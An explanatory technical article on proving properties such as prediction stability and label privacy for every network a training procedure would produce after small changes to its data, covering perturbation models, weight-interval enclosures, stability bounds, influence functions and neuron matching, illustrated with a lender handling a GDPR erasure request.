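# Verifying properties across neural networks trained on slightly different data

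## What does it mean to verify a property across a family of trained networks?

Neural network verification means proving that a trained network has some property, rather than testing it on examples, which leaves other inputs unchecked. Most researchers in the field verify one trained network at a time. A smaller number look for a single proof that covers every network the same training would have produced from slightly different data.

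Suppose a lender scores loan applicants with a network trained on past customers' records, and one customer asks it to erase hers. Article 17 of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), the GDPR, gives her that right, with some exceptions. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *The right to erasure (Articles 17 & 19 of the GDPR)* lists these, including processing that a legal obligation requires. The lender deletes the record and retrains, which produces a different network. Could any applicant's decision have changed? Any other customer might have asked instead, so the useful version of the question covers every possible deletion.

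Removing one person from the training data can change a network's decisions about other people. In *Leave-one-out Unfairness*, Black and Fredrikson (2021) trained small networks on US census records to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, a stand-in for creditworthiness, and then retrained them without one person. Removing a 39-year-old service worker with an 11th-grade education reversed the prediction for a 51-year-old self-employed woman with a bachelor's degree, though the two records have nothing obvious in common. The original network had placed her in the high-income class with confidence 0.87. The deletion changed 603 predictions, about 2% of the dataset.

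This kind of comparison reveals changes only for the people on the list and the deletion tested. Ruling out changes for a future applicant, or after a different customer's deletion request, requires a proof.

### Training as a function

A neuron multiplies each output of the previous layer by a weight, adds the results and a constant called a bias, and passes the sum $z$ through a simple non-linear function. The usual choice in this literature is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), $\max(0, z)$, which outputs 0 if $z$ is negative and $z$ otherwise. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, compares it to a switch. Layers of these neurons produce a final score, and when there are two classes, such as approve and refuse, the sign of the score decides the label. Networks of the same shape differ only in their weights and biases, which are together written $\theta$.

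Gradient descent sets them. It starts from random values and repeatedly nudges every weight in the direction that lowers the loss, a measure of how wrong the network is on the training examples. In the stochastic version each step uses a small batch $B$ of examples:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \frac{\alpha}{|B|}\sum_{(x,y)\in B}\nabla_\theta L\big(f(x,\theta),y\big)$$

Here $f(x,\theta)$ is the network's output, $L$ is the loss and $\alpha$ is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. Deleting a record changes every step whose batch contained it and every later step, because each step starts from the weights the previous one produced. A single record can therefore shift every weight in the network.

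Randomness in training comes from the initial weights, the order of the examples and even the hardware. Once the lender fixes these, along with hyperparameters such as the learning rate, training becomes a function $M$, the training procedure, that maps each dataset to one network. For the experiments in *Leave-one-out Unfairness*, Black and Fredrikson set the random seeds of their software libraries, reused the same initial weights and switched off non-deterministic operations on the graphics processor. Even with the same seed, a shuffling routine will generally produce a different order when the dataset is one record shorter. A proof that assumes a fixed order therefore applies to a lender who leaves a gap in the batch where the deleted record was and keeps every other record in place.

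### Proofs about a single network

Researchers have studied local robustness more than any other property. Given an input $x$, a neighbourhood $I(x)$ of inputs around it and a label $y$, a network is locally robust at $I(x)$ if it gives every input in $I(x)$ the label $y$. The neighbourhood is often a small box, in which each feature can change slightly. *Verification of Neural Networks' Local Differential Classification Privacy* (Reshef, Kabaha and colleagues, 2023) also uses the set of all copies of $x$ that differ only in one sensitive feature, such as gender. A box contains infinitely many inputs, so running the network on samples from it can refute the property by finding an input with the wrong label (a counterexample), but cannot prove it.

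A method for finding such proofs is sound if it declares a property true only when it is true, and complete if it proves the property whenever it is true. A method that never declares anything true is trivially sound. Completeness takes computing time, and many methods are incomplete. *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) reserves "verification" for methods that are both sound and complete, and calls sound but incomplete ones "certification". *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties* (Boetius and Leue, 2023) instead calls a verifier sound if both its positive and negative answers are correct, and complete if it terminates.

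### The general problem

To move from one network to a family, one needs a way of saying which changes to the data count. A perturbation model $T$ does this: $T(D)$ is the set of changed datasets under consideration, given the original dataset $D$. For a property $P$, the problem as Sosnin and colleagues pose it is then to prove

$$\forall D' \in T(D):\quad P\big(M(D')\big)$$

In words, for every dataset $D'$ that the perturbation model allows, the network trained on $D'$ satisfies $P$.

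Meyer, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2023) were concerned with unreliable data and reached nearly the same statement in *The Dataset Multiplicity Problem*. A deterministic learner turns a set of plausible datasets into a set of models, and a prediction is robust if no model in the set changes it by more than a chosen tolerance. Meyer and colleagues count preprocessing and hyperparameter selection as part of the learner, whereas Sosnin and colleagues hold the hyperparameters fixed. If the lender re-tunes its learning rate on the reduced dataset, a proof that assumed the old learning rate no longer applies.

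The usefulness of a proof depends on $T$, and Sosnin and colleagues define three versions of $T$ for different concerns. Removal allows every dataset made by deleting up to $n$ examples. It applies to machine unlearning, the problem of removing particular people's data from a model. The lender's case is removal with $n=1$.

Substitution replaces up to $n$ examples with the same number of arbitrary new ones. Privacy guarantees need this version because they compare datasets that differ in one person's entry, which may contain anything. Substitution also describes an attacker who can plant records of any kind.

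Under bounded change, all the examples stay in the training set, but the feature vectors and labels of up to $n$ of them may each shift by no more than a stated distance. The bound describes data poisoning, in which someone tampers with training data to corrupt the resulting model, when the attacker can make only small changes. It also describes honest errors, such as Meyer and colleagues' example of a weight column recorded with a tool that may be off by up to 5 grams.

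The analyst has to choose $T$, because the mathematics does not determine it. Suppose a salary dataset reflects pay discrimination of up to $10,000 a person. As Meyer and colleagues point out, one analyst may let women's salaries rise by up to that amount, and another may let men's fall by it. The two choices yield different sets of datasets and may lead to different verdicts on the same prediction. Albarghouthi is among the researchers who think specification is harder than verification, and verifying a property across a family of networks requires specifying $T$ as well.

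### Local differential classification privacy

The leading example is local differential classification privacy (LDCP), which comes from Reshef and colleagues. It concerns the leave-one-out family, which consists of the network trained on the full dataset and every network trained with one example omitted. LDCP holds at a neighbourhood $I(x)$ with label $y$ if every network in this family is locally robust at $I(x)$ with respect to $y$. In terms of the general problem, $T$ is removal with $n=1$ and $P$ is local robustness.

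The word "privacy" refers to what an outsider could learn from a change of label. Suppose the outsider can query the lender's network but sees only its decisions. If a certain profile is approved when one customer's record is in the training data and refused when it isn't, the outsider can tell from the decision whether the record was there. Where LDCP holds, the labels in the neighbourhood are the same with or without the record. Reshef and colleagues propose checking LDCP at each input on a list, with a neighbourhood containing only that input, as a defence against attacks that infer who was in the training set from labels alone.

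Differential privacy, the standard notion in the field, constrains the probabilities of outcomes. A randomised training procedure $M$ is $(\epsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if, for all pairs of datasets $A$ and $B$ that differ in one entry and for every set $S$ of possible outcomes, $\Pr[M(A)\in S] \le e^{\epsilon}\,\Pr[M(B)\in S]+\delta$. When $\epsilon$ is small, no outcome is much more likely under one dataset than under its neighbour, though $\delta$ allows a small probability of failure.

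The definition of differential privacy covers all datasets, including ones the lender will never hold, while LDCP concerns only the dataset at hand and involves no probabilities. Differential privacy also counts any change in the model, even one that, as *Leave-one-out Unfairness* notes, alters nobody's prediction. A deterministic procedure therefore fails the definition if swapping one record changes the weights, because when $S$ contains only $M(A)$, the inequality becomes $1 \le 0+\delta$. Private training has to add noise, and Reshef and colleagues object that the noise lowers accuracy and that loose mathematical analysis makes designers add more of it than they need. LDCP is meaningful for a network trained without added noise.

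The price is a much narrower promise. It covers labels and not scores, at the chosen neighbourhoods, for one omitted record, and it lapses when the dataset changes. (Individual differential privacy, one of several notions in between, sharpens the probabilistic bound for particular people in the dataset.)

### Separate properties and relations between networks

The label $y$ in LDCP is fixed in advance, which makes the property simpler to check. Boetius and Leue explain why this helps in the corresponding case of a single network. If the reference input is fixed and its class is known, one run of the network is enough to tell whether another input near it is a counterexample. Without a fixed reference, the verifier has to compare runs, and the specification becomes a hyperproperty, meaning a property that relates several executions to one another.

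Something similar happens when comparing networks. If the label $y$ is given, a verifier can check each network separately, and one network that assigns a different label to some input in $I(x)$ refutes the claim. The statement "all networks in the family agree on the label of every input in $I(x)$" doesn't specify a label, so refuting it takes two networks that disagree on the same input.

LDCP is stronger than this kind of agreement. If deletions changed nothing, the networks would be identical and so would agree everywhere, but LDCP would still fail wherever their common decision boundary cut through the neighbourhood. LDCP also doesn't follow from each network being locally robust with respect to its own label, since half the family might approve everybody in $I(x)$ while the other half refused them. The lender asked about agreement, which is equivalent to LDCP for a single applicant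 if the neighbourhood contains only that applicant and $y$ is the current network's label.

### Counting the family

With $N$ examples and at most one removal, there are $N+1$ datasets to train on. For $N = 10{,}000$ that makes 10,001 training runs and as many robustness checks. At one second per run the training alone would take just under three hours, which is tolerable, but real networks take longer and each robustness check is slow in its own right; Reshef and colleagues designed their method to avoid this cost. Allow up to ten removals and the count becomes

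$$\sum_{k=0}^{10}\binom{10000}{k}\approx 2.7\times 10^{33}$$

At one second each, training would take about $9\times 10^{25}$ years. For substitution and bounded change with real-valued features, there are infinitely many possible datasets, so we cannot train on every one.

### Enclosing the weights

Instead of listing datasets, one can find a set $\Theta$ of weight settings that contains $M(D')$ for every allowed $D'$, then prove that every setting in $\Theta$ satisfies $P$. Usually $\Theta$ is a box made of intervals, each giving the lower and upper limits of one weight or bias. Reshef and colleagues call a network with intervals for weights a hyper-network. The settings that training can produce form the reachable parameter set. $\Theta$ is an over-approximation of this set because it contains all of those settings and, nearly always, many others.

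If the proof goes through, $P$ holds for the whole family, because every network in the family sits inside $\Theta$. Sosnin and colleagues express this as an inequality. Let $J(\theta)$ measure how close a network comes to violating $P$, with a violation once $J$ exceeds some limit. Then

$$\max_{D'\in T(D)} J\big(M(D')\big)\;\le\;\max_{\theta\in\Theta} J(\theta)$$

since the maximum on the right runs over a larger set. If the right-hand side stays within the limit, so does the left. Nobody has to compute the right-hand side exactly, either; any upper bound within the limit will do. The number of datasets has dropped out of this step, although a larger family will usually need a larger box.

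When a proof fails, the property may still hold for every trained network. Suppose the lender's network is a single weighted sum, $w_1\times\text{income}-w_2\times\text{debt}+0.5$, and approves when the result is at least zero. Training on the full data gives $w_1=w_2=1$, and training after the deletion gives $w_1=w_2=2$. The box lets each weight lie anywhere from 1 to 2. For an applicant with income 1 and debt 0.5, the lowest score in the box is $1-2\times 0.5+0.5=0.5$, so one calculation proves that both networks approve. For an applicant with income 1 and debt 1, both networks give 0.5 and approve again. But the box also contains $w_1=1$, $w_2=2$, which gives $-0.5$, so the proof fails because of a network that neither training run produces. A complete verifier would not help, because it would correctly report that the box contains a network that refuses the loan.

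A proof can also fail because the bound on $J$ was loose or because $P$ is false, and the lender cannot tell which from the failure. Sphynx, the tool Reshef and colleagues built, outputs "not LDCP" whenever its proof fails. They describe this answer as conservative, and it is not a refutation. Refuting $P$ requires a dataset in $T(D)$ whose trained network violates the property. Finding a weight setting in $\Theta$ that violates it is not enough unless someone also finds a dataset in $T(D)$ that produces those weights.

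Even a successful proof covers the whole family only if $\Theta$ encloses it. Sphynx predicts its intervals from a sample of retrained networks, so its enclosure holds with high probability and under statistical assumptions. Abstract Gradient Training, the method of Sosnin and colleagues, bounds the training steps and needs no sample, but its guarantee covers only runs with the same data order, initial weights and hyperparameters. With either method, the box must be small enough for the proof to succeed, but no valid box can be smaller than the distance the weights move when a record is removed.

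## Why do networks trained on almost the same data end up with similar weights?

Suppose the lender trains its network twice, from the same initial weights and in the same data order, on two datasets that differ in one record. The runs are identical until a batch contains that record, which makes their weights slightly different. Many later batches are the same in both runs, and whether the final weights are close depends mostly on how much training on these shared batches increases or reduces the difference.

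Researchers study the question under the name algorithmic stability, meaning how little a training procedure's result changes when one training example changes. Most of them want it for another purpose, which is to show that a model that does well on its training data will also do well on new data. Hardt, Recht and Singer (2015), in *Train faster, generalize better*, work with uniform stability, a definition they take from Bousquet and Elisseeff. Write $\ell(\theta;z)$ for the loss of weights $\theta$ on an example $z$, since $L$ has another job below. A training procedure $M$ is $\epsilon$-uniformly stable if, for all datasets $D$ and $D'$ of equal size that differ in one example, and for every $z$,

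$$\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(M(D);z)-\ell(M(D');z)\big]\le\epsilon$$

where the expectation averages over the randomness of training. Close weights guarantee a small change in loss, but two networks can have the same losses and very different weights. A proof over weight intervals needs the weights themselves to be close. Fortunately, that is what Hardt and colleagues bound on the way to their result.

### One step of two runs

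Let $\theta_t$ and $\theta'_t$ be the weights of the two runs after $t$ steps, and let $d_t=\|\theta_t-\theta'_t\|$ be the Euclidean distance between them. The argument assumes that the loss gradient on any single example is never longer than $L$ (the gradient bound) and changes by at most $\beta$ (the smoothness constant) for each unit of distance the weights move.

On a shared batch both runs apply the same update, $G(\theta)=\theta-\alpha g(\theta)$, where $\alpha$ is the step size and $g$ is the average gradient over the batch. Then

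$$\|G(\theta_t)-G(\theta'_t)\|\le\|\theta_t-\theta'_t\|+\alpha\|g(\theta_t)-g(\theta'_t)\|\le(1+\alpha\beta)\,d_t$$

Now take a batch of $b$ examples, one of which differs between the runs. Evaluated at the same weights, the two average gradients can differ by at most $2L/b$, which happens when the two versions of the example pull in opposite directions with full force. Adding this to the growth above gives the recursion:

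$$d_{t+1}\le(1+\alpha\beta)\,d_t+\begin{cases}2\alpha L/b&\text{if the batch contains the differing example}\\0&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Hardt and colleagues derive the bound for batches of one and for substitution, but it also covers deletion. If the lender leaves the deleted example's place in the batch empty and still divides by $b$, the missing gradient contributes at most $\alpha L/b$. If the lender divides by $b-1$ instead, the contribution can reach $2\alpha L/b$, as with substitution.

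### Convex losses

A loss is convex if it never curves downward, so its graph is shaped like a bowl or a trough. Logistic regression, which is a network with no hidden layer, has a convex loss, but networks with hidden layers generally don't.

The case of a single weight shows why convexity matters. Let $h$ be the average curvature of the loss between the two runs' weights. A step on an example that both runs share multiplies the gap between them by $1-\alpha h$. Smoothness allows any $h$ from $-\beta$ to $\beta$. If $h$ is negative, the step pushes the runs apart, as if down opposite sides of a ridge, and the worst case, $h=-\beta$, gives the factor $1+\alpha\beta$. Convexity rules out negative $h$, so the factor lies between $-1$ and $1$ as long as $\alpha\le 2/\beta$. With many weights, the same holds in every direction, so only the step on the differing example can widen the gap.

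If each step uses one randomly chosen example out of $n$, the differing one comes up with probability $1/n$ and adds at most $2\alpha_t L$. Over $T$ steps this gives the bound of Hardt and colleagues:

$$\mathbb{E}[d_T]\le\frac{2L}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\alpha_t$$

Multiplying this bound on the distance between the weights by $L$ gives a bound on uniform stability. In full-batch training, where every step uses the whole dataset, the differing example adds at most $2\alpha_t L/n$ to the distance at each step. The bound on the total distance is the same, but it holds for every run instead of only on average.

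Take $n=30{,}000$, $L=\beta=1$, $\alpha=0.1$ and 320 full-batch steps. The step sizes add up to 32 and the bound is $2\times 32/30{,}000\approx 0.0021$. If the lender's loss were convex, every network in the leave-one-out family would lie within 0.0021 of its current weights, and an interval of ±0.0021 around each weight would enclose the family without a single retraining run. (The box is roomier than the distance suggests. With a million weights its corners are a thousand times further out, at about 2.1.)

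Small batches make the average misleading. *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker, 2026) points out that, for a fixed run, the same argument bounds each example's effect by counting only the steps that used it. In 320 steps of one example each, most of the 30,000 records are never used, and deleting one of those changes nothing. Deleting a record that was used once can move the weights by up to 0.2. The average is still about 0.0021, but a proof that covers every deletion has to allow for 0.2.

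The bound improves if the loss is strongly convex, meaning that its curvature is at least some $\gamma>0$ in every direction. Shared steps then pull the runs together. Hardt and colleagues show that with a constant step size of at most $1/\beta$, the expected distance never exceeds $2L/(\gamma n)$, however long training lasts. They have to confine the weights to a bounded region because the gradients of a strongly convex loss are not bounded everywhere.

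Smoothness matters as much as convexity, and ReLU networks violate the smoothness assumption because a ReLU has a kink at zero, where its gradient jumps. *Uniform Stability and Generalization Error of GD and SGD on Fixed-Point Parameters* (2026) cites a result of Bassily and colleagues that, for convex losses with kinks, the worst-case distance is of order $\alpha LT/n+\alpha L\sqrt{T}$. The second term doesn't contain $n$, so more data does not shrink it. In the example above, this term is about 1.8, ignoring constants. The 2026 paper also shows that rounding the weights to fixed-point numbers can push two runs apart even on a smooth convex loss. In the case it constructs, the gap grows in proportion to the number of steps.

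### Deep networks

Without convexity the growth factor returns. For full-batch training with a constant step the recursion adds up to

$$d_T\le\frac{2L}{n\beta}\Big((1+\alpha\beta)^T-1\Big)$$

With the same numbers, $1.1^{320}$ is about $1.8\times10^{13}$ and the bound comes to $1.2\times10^{9}$, which is far looser than a trivial limit based on step size. Each step moves a run by at most $\alpha L=0.1$, so after 320 steps each run is at most 32 from the initial weights, and the two are at most 64 apart. This trivial limit grows by 0.2 per step, and the recursion's bound exceeds it from step 136 onward. The trivial limit doesn't explain why the weights end up similar either, because it would hold even if the two runs had no training data in common.

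Hardt and colleagues do have a theorem for non-convex losses, which relies on small steps and luck with the data order. The step sizes must not increase and must satisfy $\alpha_t\le c/t$ for some constant $c$. In a random order the differing example is unlikely to come up early: the chance that it appears in the first $t_0$ steps is at most $t_0/n$. By the time it does appear, the steps are usually too small to amplify the gap much. For losses between 0 and 1, and writing $p$ for $1/(1+\beta c)$, the result is

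$$\epsilon\le\frac{T^{1-p}\,(2cL^2)^{p}}{(1-p)(n-1)}$$

With $c=1$ and the other numbers as before, this is only about 0.0017, but 320 steps of size $1/t$ add up to just 6.3, compared with 32 for the constant step size. Reaching 32 would take around $4\times10^{13}$ steps. The theorem also averages over data orders, whereas the lender has fixed one, and the deleted record may have been in the first batch. In full-batch training it always is, and Hardt and colleagues report that they could not prove any reasonable form of stability for that case.

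Papers still use the step-size condition a decade later. *Stability, Complexity and Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds* (2025) follows the original proof almost line by line, with steps that shrink like $1/k$. The review of stability results in *Generalization Bounds of Stochastic Gradient Descent in Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) repeats the theorem in the same form. The theory therefore explains why weights stay close in convex problems, but it gives nothing usable for ordinary deep training without further assumptions.

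### Measured distances

In real training runs, the two networks' weights stay much closer together than the recursion guarantees. Hardt and colleagues trained pairs of networks with the same random seed on datasets that differed in one randomly chosen example, and recorded the Euclidean distance between corresponding layers every 100 updates. They used convolutional networks on image datasets (MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet) and a recurrent language model on the Penn Treebank. The distance grew more slowly than linearly in the number of steps, even in cases where their theory gives an exponential bound, and they call their bounds pessimistic.

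The timing of the differing example also mattered. When the runs used it at the first step, the distance between their weights could grow much faster afterwards, most of all on ImageNet. This fits the idea behind the non-convex theorem. It also makes it harder to prove a property for every possible deletion, because the proof must cover the customer whose record is used first.

These are the most direct measurements of the quantity that determines how small a box can be, but they only cover replacing random examples. The width of the lender's intervals depends on the most influential record in its data, which a random draw will seldom include.

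### From a worst case to an estimate

The recursion assumes that at every step the loss curves downward as steeply as $\beta$ allows, exactly along the line between the two runs, and that the differing example always pulls with full force $L$. Training is unlikely to do this for long. For a small change in the data, both worst cases can give way to the actual quantities. Let $H_t$ be the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss, at $\theta_t$. Leaving $z$ out of full-batch training, with the divisor still $n$, then shifts the weights by approximately $\delta_t$, where

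$$\delta_{t+1}=(I-\alpha H_t)\,\delta_t+\frac{\alpha}{n}\nabla\ell(\theta_t;z),\qquad\delta_0=0$$

This is the same recursion, but it keeps the direction of each push. The shift shrinks in directions where the loss curves upward, and an example the network already fits well produces almost no push. Researchers in data attribution, who trace a model's behaviour back to its training examples, call this approach unrolled differentiation. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) describes it as differentiating through the training trajectory. The full expression is cumbersome, and several groups work on approximations.

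Suppose training settles at a minimum $\hat\theta$ where the Hessian $H$ has only positive curvature. The shift then stops changing when the two terms balance, at

$$\delta=\frac{1}{n}\,H^{-1}\nabla\ell(\hat\theta;z)$$

This is the influence-function estimate of the effect of deleting $z$. Influence functions come from robust statistics, and Koh and Liang (2017) adapted them to modern machine learning in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*. Their derivation uses only the minimum, not the training run. If the curvature is at least $\gamma$ everywhere, the estimated shift is at most $L/(\gamma n)$. This is half the strongly convex bound, as expected, because that bound is for a substitution, which is a deletion and an insertion.

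Where the assumptions hold, the estimate is very accurate. Koh and Liang trained a regularised logistic regression on 55,000 MNIST digits, then retrained it 500 times, each time leaving out one of the 500 training images with the largest estimated influence on a test image. The predicted and actual changes in test loss matched closely. They also tested a convolutional network with 2,616 parameters that had not converged. Its Hessian had some negative curvature, so they added a damping term, which acts like extra upward curvature in every direction. For this network, the correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.86 over the 100 most influential images.

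That second result is less relevant to the lender than it looks, because Koh and Liang retrained the convolutional network starting from its trained weights. Each network in the leave-one-out family is instead trained from the initial weights.

### Why the estimate fails for deep networks

The formula requires the loss to have a single minimum with positive curvature in every direction, and deep networks don't have such a minimum. In a ReLU network, doubling all the weights going into a neuron (and its bias) and halving those coming out leaves the outputs exactly the same. Every minimum of the unregularised loss therefore lies in a flat valley, where the Hessian has a direction of zero curvature and $H^{-1}$ doesn't exist.

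*Set-Valued Sensitivity Analysis of Deep Neural Networks* (Wang, Wang and Ban, 2025) gives a small example. A network computes $w_1w_2x$ and trains on two points, $(1,2)$ and $(2,4)$. Any pair of weights with $w_1w_2=2$ fits both perfectly, so the solutions form a curve. If both inputs shrink by a fifth, the solutions move to the curve $w_1w_2=2.5$. For a network whose original weights were $(w_1,w_2)=(1,2)$, one new solution is about 0.2 away, but another, $(2.5,1)$, is 1.8 away. The data alone don't determine which solution retraining will find.

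The initial weights do. When the steps are very small, gradient descent changes $w_1^2$ and $w_2^2$ by equal amounts, so their difference never changes. A run that ended at $(1,2)$ had a difference of $-3$ from the start. A second run from the same initial weights keeps that difference and ends near $(1.19,2.10)$, about 0.2 away. Flat valleys offer plenty of distant solutions, and here it is the shared starting point that keeps the two runs together. (Different seeds are another matter, and a later one.)

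Wang and colleagues prove a more general result about the valleys for fully connected ReLU networks trained with squared loss. Under a rank condition on the derivatives, a small change in the training inputs moves the whole set of solutions by at most a constant times the size of the change. Near a given solution, each new solution for a layer's weights is close to an old one. The constant may be large, and the theorem covers changes to features but not deletions. It also doesn't determine where in the set a particular training run will end up.

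The influence estimate proved unreliable in experiments on larger networks. In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) report that it was fairly accurate for small convolutional networks but often wrong for very deep and wide ones such as ResNet-50, and highly imprecise on ImageNet. The cause was unclear, so Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) re-examined the procedures researchers use to validate the estimates in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*.

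Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, give the most useful diagnosis. They deleted 20 random examples, one at a time, and compared the change in test loss that influence functions predicted with three alternatives. One was retraining from the original initial weights, as in the leave-one-out family. Another was further training from the trained weights. The last was a quantity they call the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). To compute it, they start at the trained weights and raise the loss on the deleted example, while penalising both changes in the predictions on the training data and movement of the weights. The correlations on MNIST were:

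| Network | Retrained from initial weights | Retrained from trained weights | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

With only 20 deletions, the numbers in the first two columns are noisy. The perceptron's −0.55 probably comes from a few extreme cases, since its rank correlation was 0.01. The contrast with the last column is still clear. Influence functions accurately describe a small, local adjustment to a finished network, but the lender is asking about a new training run.

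Bae and colleagues trace most of the mismatch to three causes. Retraining from the initial weights can reach a different minimum, and damping holds the estimate close to the old weights. Networks also usually stop training before they reach a minimum, so some of the change from retraining comes from the additional training. The error from treating the response as linear was much smaller for most networks, although it rose sharply when they removed more examples. Unlike Basu and colleagues, they found that depth had no strong effect.

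The weights may still have moved only a little, because the influence formula can predict even a small change badly, and Bae and colleagues measured differences in outputs and losses, not in weights. But their results do rule out using the formula to set weight intervals for a deep network, even as a rough guide.

The more recent *Distributional Training Data Attribution* instead treats the trained weights as a random draw, because training is random, and measures how deleting an example shifts their distribution. This makes sense for non-convex losses, where there is no unique minimum to follow. It does not serve the lender's purpose, however, because a shift in the distribution does not limit where one run with a fixed seed ends up.

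### Narrowing the gap between theory and practice

Regularisation is an obvious thing to try because it adds upward curvature. Weight decay at rate $\mu$ shrinks every weight a little at each step, and Hardt and colleagues show that it lowers the growth factor to $1+\alpha(\beta-\mu)$. Once $\mu$ exceeds $\beta$, shared steps pull the runs together, but in the worked example that would take a decay rate above 1. Bae and colleagues used a rate of $5\times10^{-4}$ for their convolutional networks, which would lower the bound of $1.2\times10^9$ by only about 1%. Gradient clipping and dropout reduce $L$, which lowers the bound proportionally but doesn't change the exponential. In practice, weight decay seems to help more than the bound suggests. In Bae and colleagues' experiments, every component of the mismatch shrank as they increased weight decay.

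Another approach is to average over the training sets that the underlying distribution is likely to produce. Kuzborskij and Lampert's data-dependent stability does this, whereas uniform stability takes the worst case over all datasets. Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker find that analytic bounds are vacuous under either definition, even for small multilayer perceptrons. Replacing the unknown constants with numerical estimates tightens the bounds, but they are then no longer guaranteed to hold. On a toy dataset, the estimated version of Kuzborskij and Lampert's bound was consistently below the quantity it was supposed to limit. An average over datasets would also not show what happens with the lender's own dataset, so Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker define stability at one observed dataset and bound it by computing limits on the weights for the particular training run.

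Very wide networks offer the best theoretical reason to expect small movements. Consider a network with one hidden layer of $m$ neurons,

$$f(x)=\frac{1}{\sqrt m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}a_j\,\sigma(w_j\cdot x)$$

where each $a_j$ is fixed at $1$ or $-1$ and $\sigma$ is a smooth activation function. Because many neurons share the work, training can change the output by a given amount while moving each $w_j$ by only about $1/\sqrt m$. The network stays near its initial weights, and there it behaves almost like a linear model. Bae and colleagues saw a sign of this when they widened a perceptron and the linearisation error fell, in line with earlier findings by Lee and colleagues.

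Near-linearity matters because it almost restores convexity. For the squared loss $\tfrac12(f-y)^2$ the Hessian is

$$\nabla f\,\nabla f^{\top}+(f-y)\,\nabla^2 f$$

Only the second term can add downward curvature, and its size is at most $C/\sqrt m$ because each neuron appears in only one term of the sum. The constant $C$ depends on the inputs, the activation function and the size of the errors. For small enough steps, the growth factor therefore drops from $1+\alpha\beta$ to $1+\alpha C/\sqrt m$. With $C=1$ in the worked example, the bound on the distance is about 0.015 at a width of 100 and about 0.0025 at a width of 10,000, which is close to the convex value of 0.0021.

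That is far better than $10^9$, but the errors must stay bounded throughout both runs, and the activation must be smooth, which excludes ReLUs unless one also controls how many of them switch on or off. A wider network also has more weights, so the corners of its box are farther from the center. Most importantly, the calculation holds only near the initial weights. If the hidden weights have to move far from there to fit the data, the growth factor applies again.

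## When do retrained networks end up far apart, in weights or in predictions?

In the stability results, both runs in each pair began from the same initial weights. If the lender also changes the random seed, two networks can make identical decisions with weights that are far apart. One reason is that the neurons in a hidden layer can be reordered, along with their weights, without changing the network's output.

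### Swapping two neurons

Take a network with one input and two hidden neurons:

$$f(x)=a_1\max(0,w_1x)+a_2\max(0,w_2x)$$

Suppose one training run ends at $w=(1,-1)$ and $a=(1,-1)$. The first neuron responds to positive inputs, the second to negative ones, and the output is $f(x)=x$. With another seed the neurons are swapped, at $w=(-1,1)$ and $a=(-1,1)$. The output is still $x$, because the order of the two terms doesn't affect their sum, but the distance between the two weight settings is 4.

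The two networks compute the same function, but a box around both has to let each of the four weights range from −1 to 1. At $x=1$ both networks output 1, but the box also contains $w=(1,1)$ and $a=(-1,-1)$, which gives −2. So no proof over this box can show that the score at $x=1$ is positive, and the same problem occurs at every other input except zero.

A layer of $m$ neurons has $m!$ orderings, or about $8\times10^{374}$ for 200 neurons, the size of the network that Black and Fredrikson trained on census records. Intervals taken across seeds can therefore be wide simply because matching neurons are in different positions.

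### Matching neurons

*Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2023) gives algorithms for undoing such swaps. They search for a reordering of one network's neurons that brings its weights, or its neurons' outputs on the same data, as close as possible to the other network's. *The Butterfly Effect* (Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues, 2025) uses these algorithms. The search is approximate, but this doesn't invalidate a proof. Reordering neurons doesn't change the function the network computes, so a property proved for the reordered network also holds for the original. In the two-neuron example, matching shrinks the box to a single point.

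Real networks trained from different seeds differ in more than the order of their neurons. Kwok and colleagues report that earlier studies found matching makes such networks somewhat more compatible but generally doesn't bring their weights much closer together. Matching also requires both networks, so it can't be applied to a member of the family that nobody has trained.

### The line between two networks

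A box that contains two networks also contains every network on the straight line between them. This gives a quick test of whether a proof over the box has any chance. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, measure the error barrier, which is the highest error $E$ on the line minus the average error at its ends:

$$\max_{0\le\lambda\le1}E\big(\lambda\theta_1+(1-\lambda)\theta_2\big)-\tfrac12\big(E(\theta_1)+E(\theta_2)\big)$$

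If the barrier is about zero, the networks are linearly mode connected. To allow for noise, the paper counts any barrier under 2 percentage points as zero.

They trained pairs of image classifiers from the same initial weights but with different data orders and different random alterations of the images. A small network on MNIST passed the test. For all the larger networks, on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the error on the line rose to the level of random guessing. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so some network on the line labels only about one image in ten correctly. Every box around the pair contains that network, so even a perfect verifier can prove that the correct label is kept for at most about one image in ten.

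The barrier disappears if the two runs share enough of their early training. Frankle and colleagues trained a network partway, copied it and finished training the copies separately. Copies of a ResNet-20 (a 20-layer convolutional network with shortcut connections between layers) stayed linearly connected if the split came after 3% of training on CIFAR-10. For VGG-16, another convolutional network, 1.5% was enough, while two networks on ImageNet needed 16% and 20%. Giving the CIFAR-10 copies a full-length training run after the split made no difference, so they didn't stay connected just because they had less time to drift apart. *Model Merging* (2026) restates the finding.

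Sharing initial weights can matter more than sharing data. Frankle and colleagues cite an experiment by Nagarajan and Kolter, who trained small networks from the same initial weights on non-overlapping parts of MNIST and found that the error stayed constant along the straight line between the trained weights. This is necessary but not sufficient for the error to stay constant throughout a box of weights containing both networks, since the box contains far more than that line.

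### Tiny changes early in training

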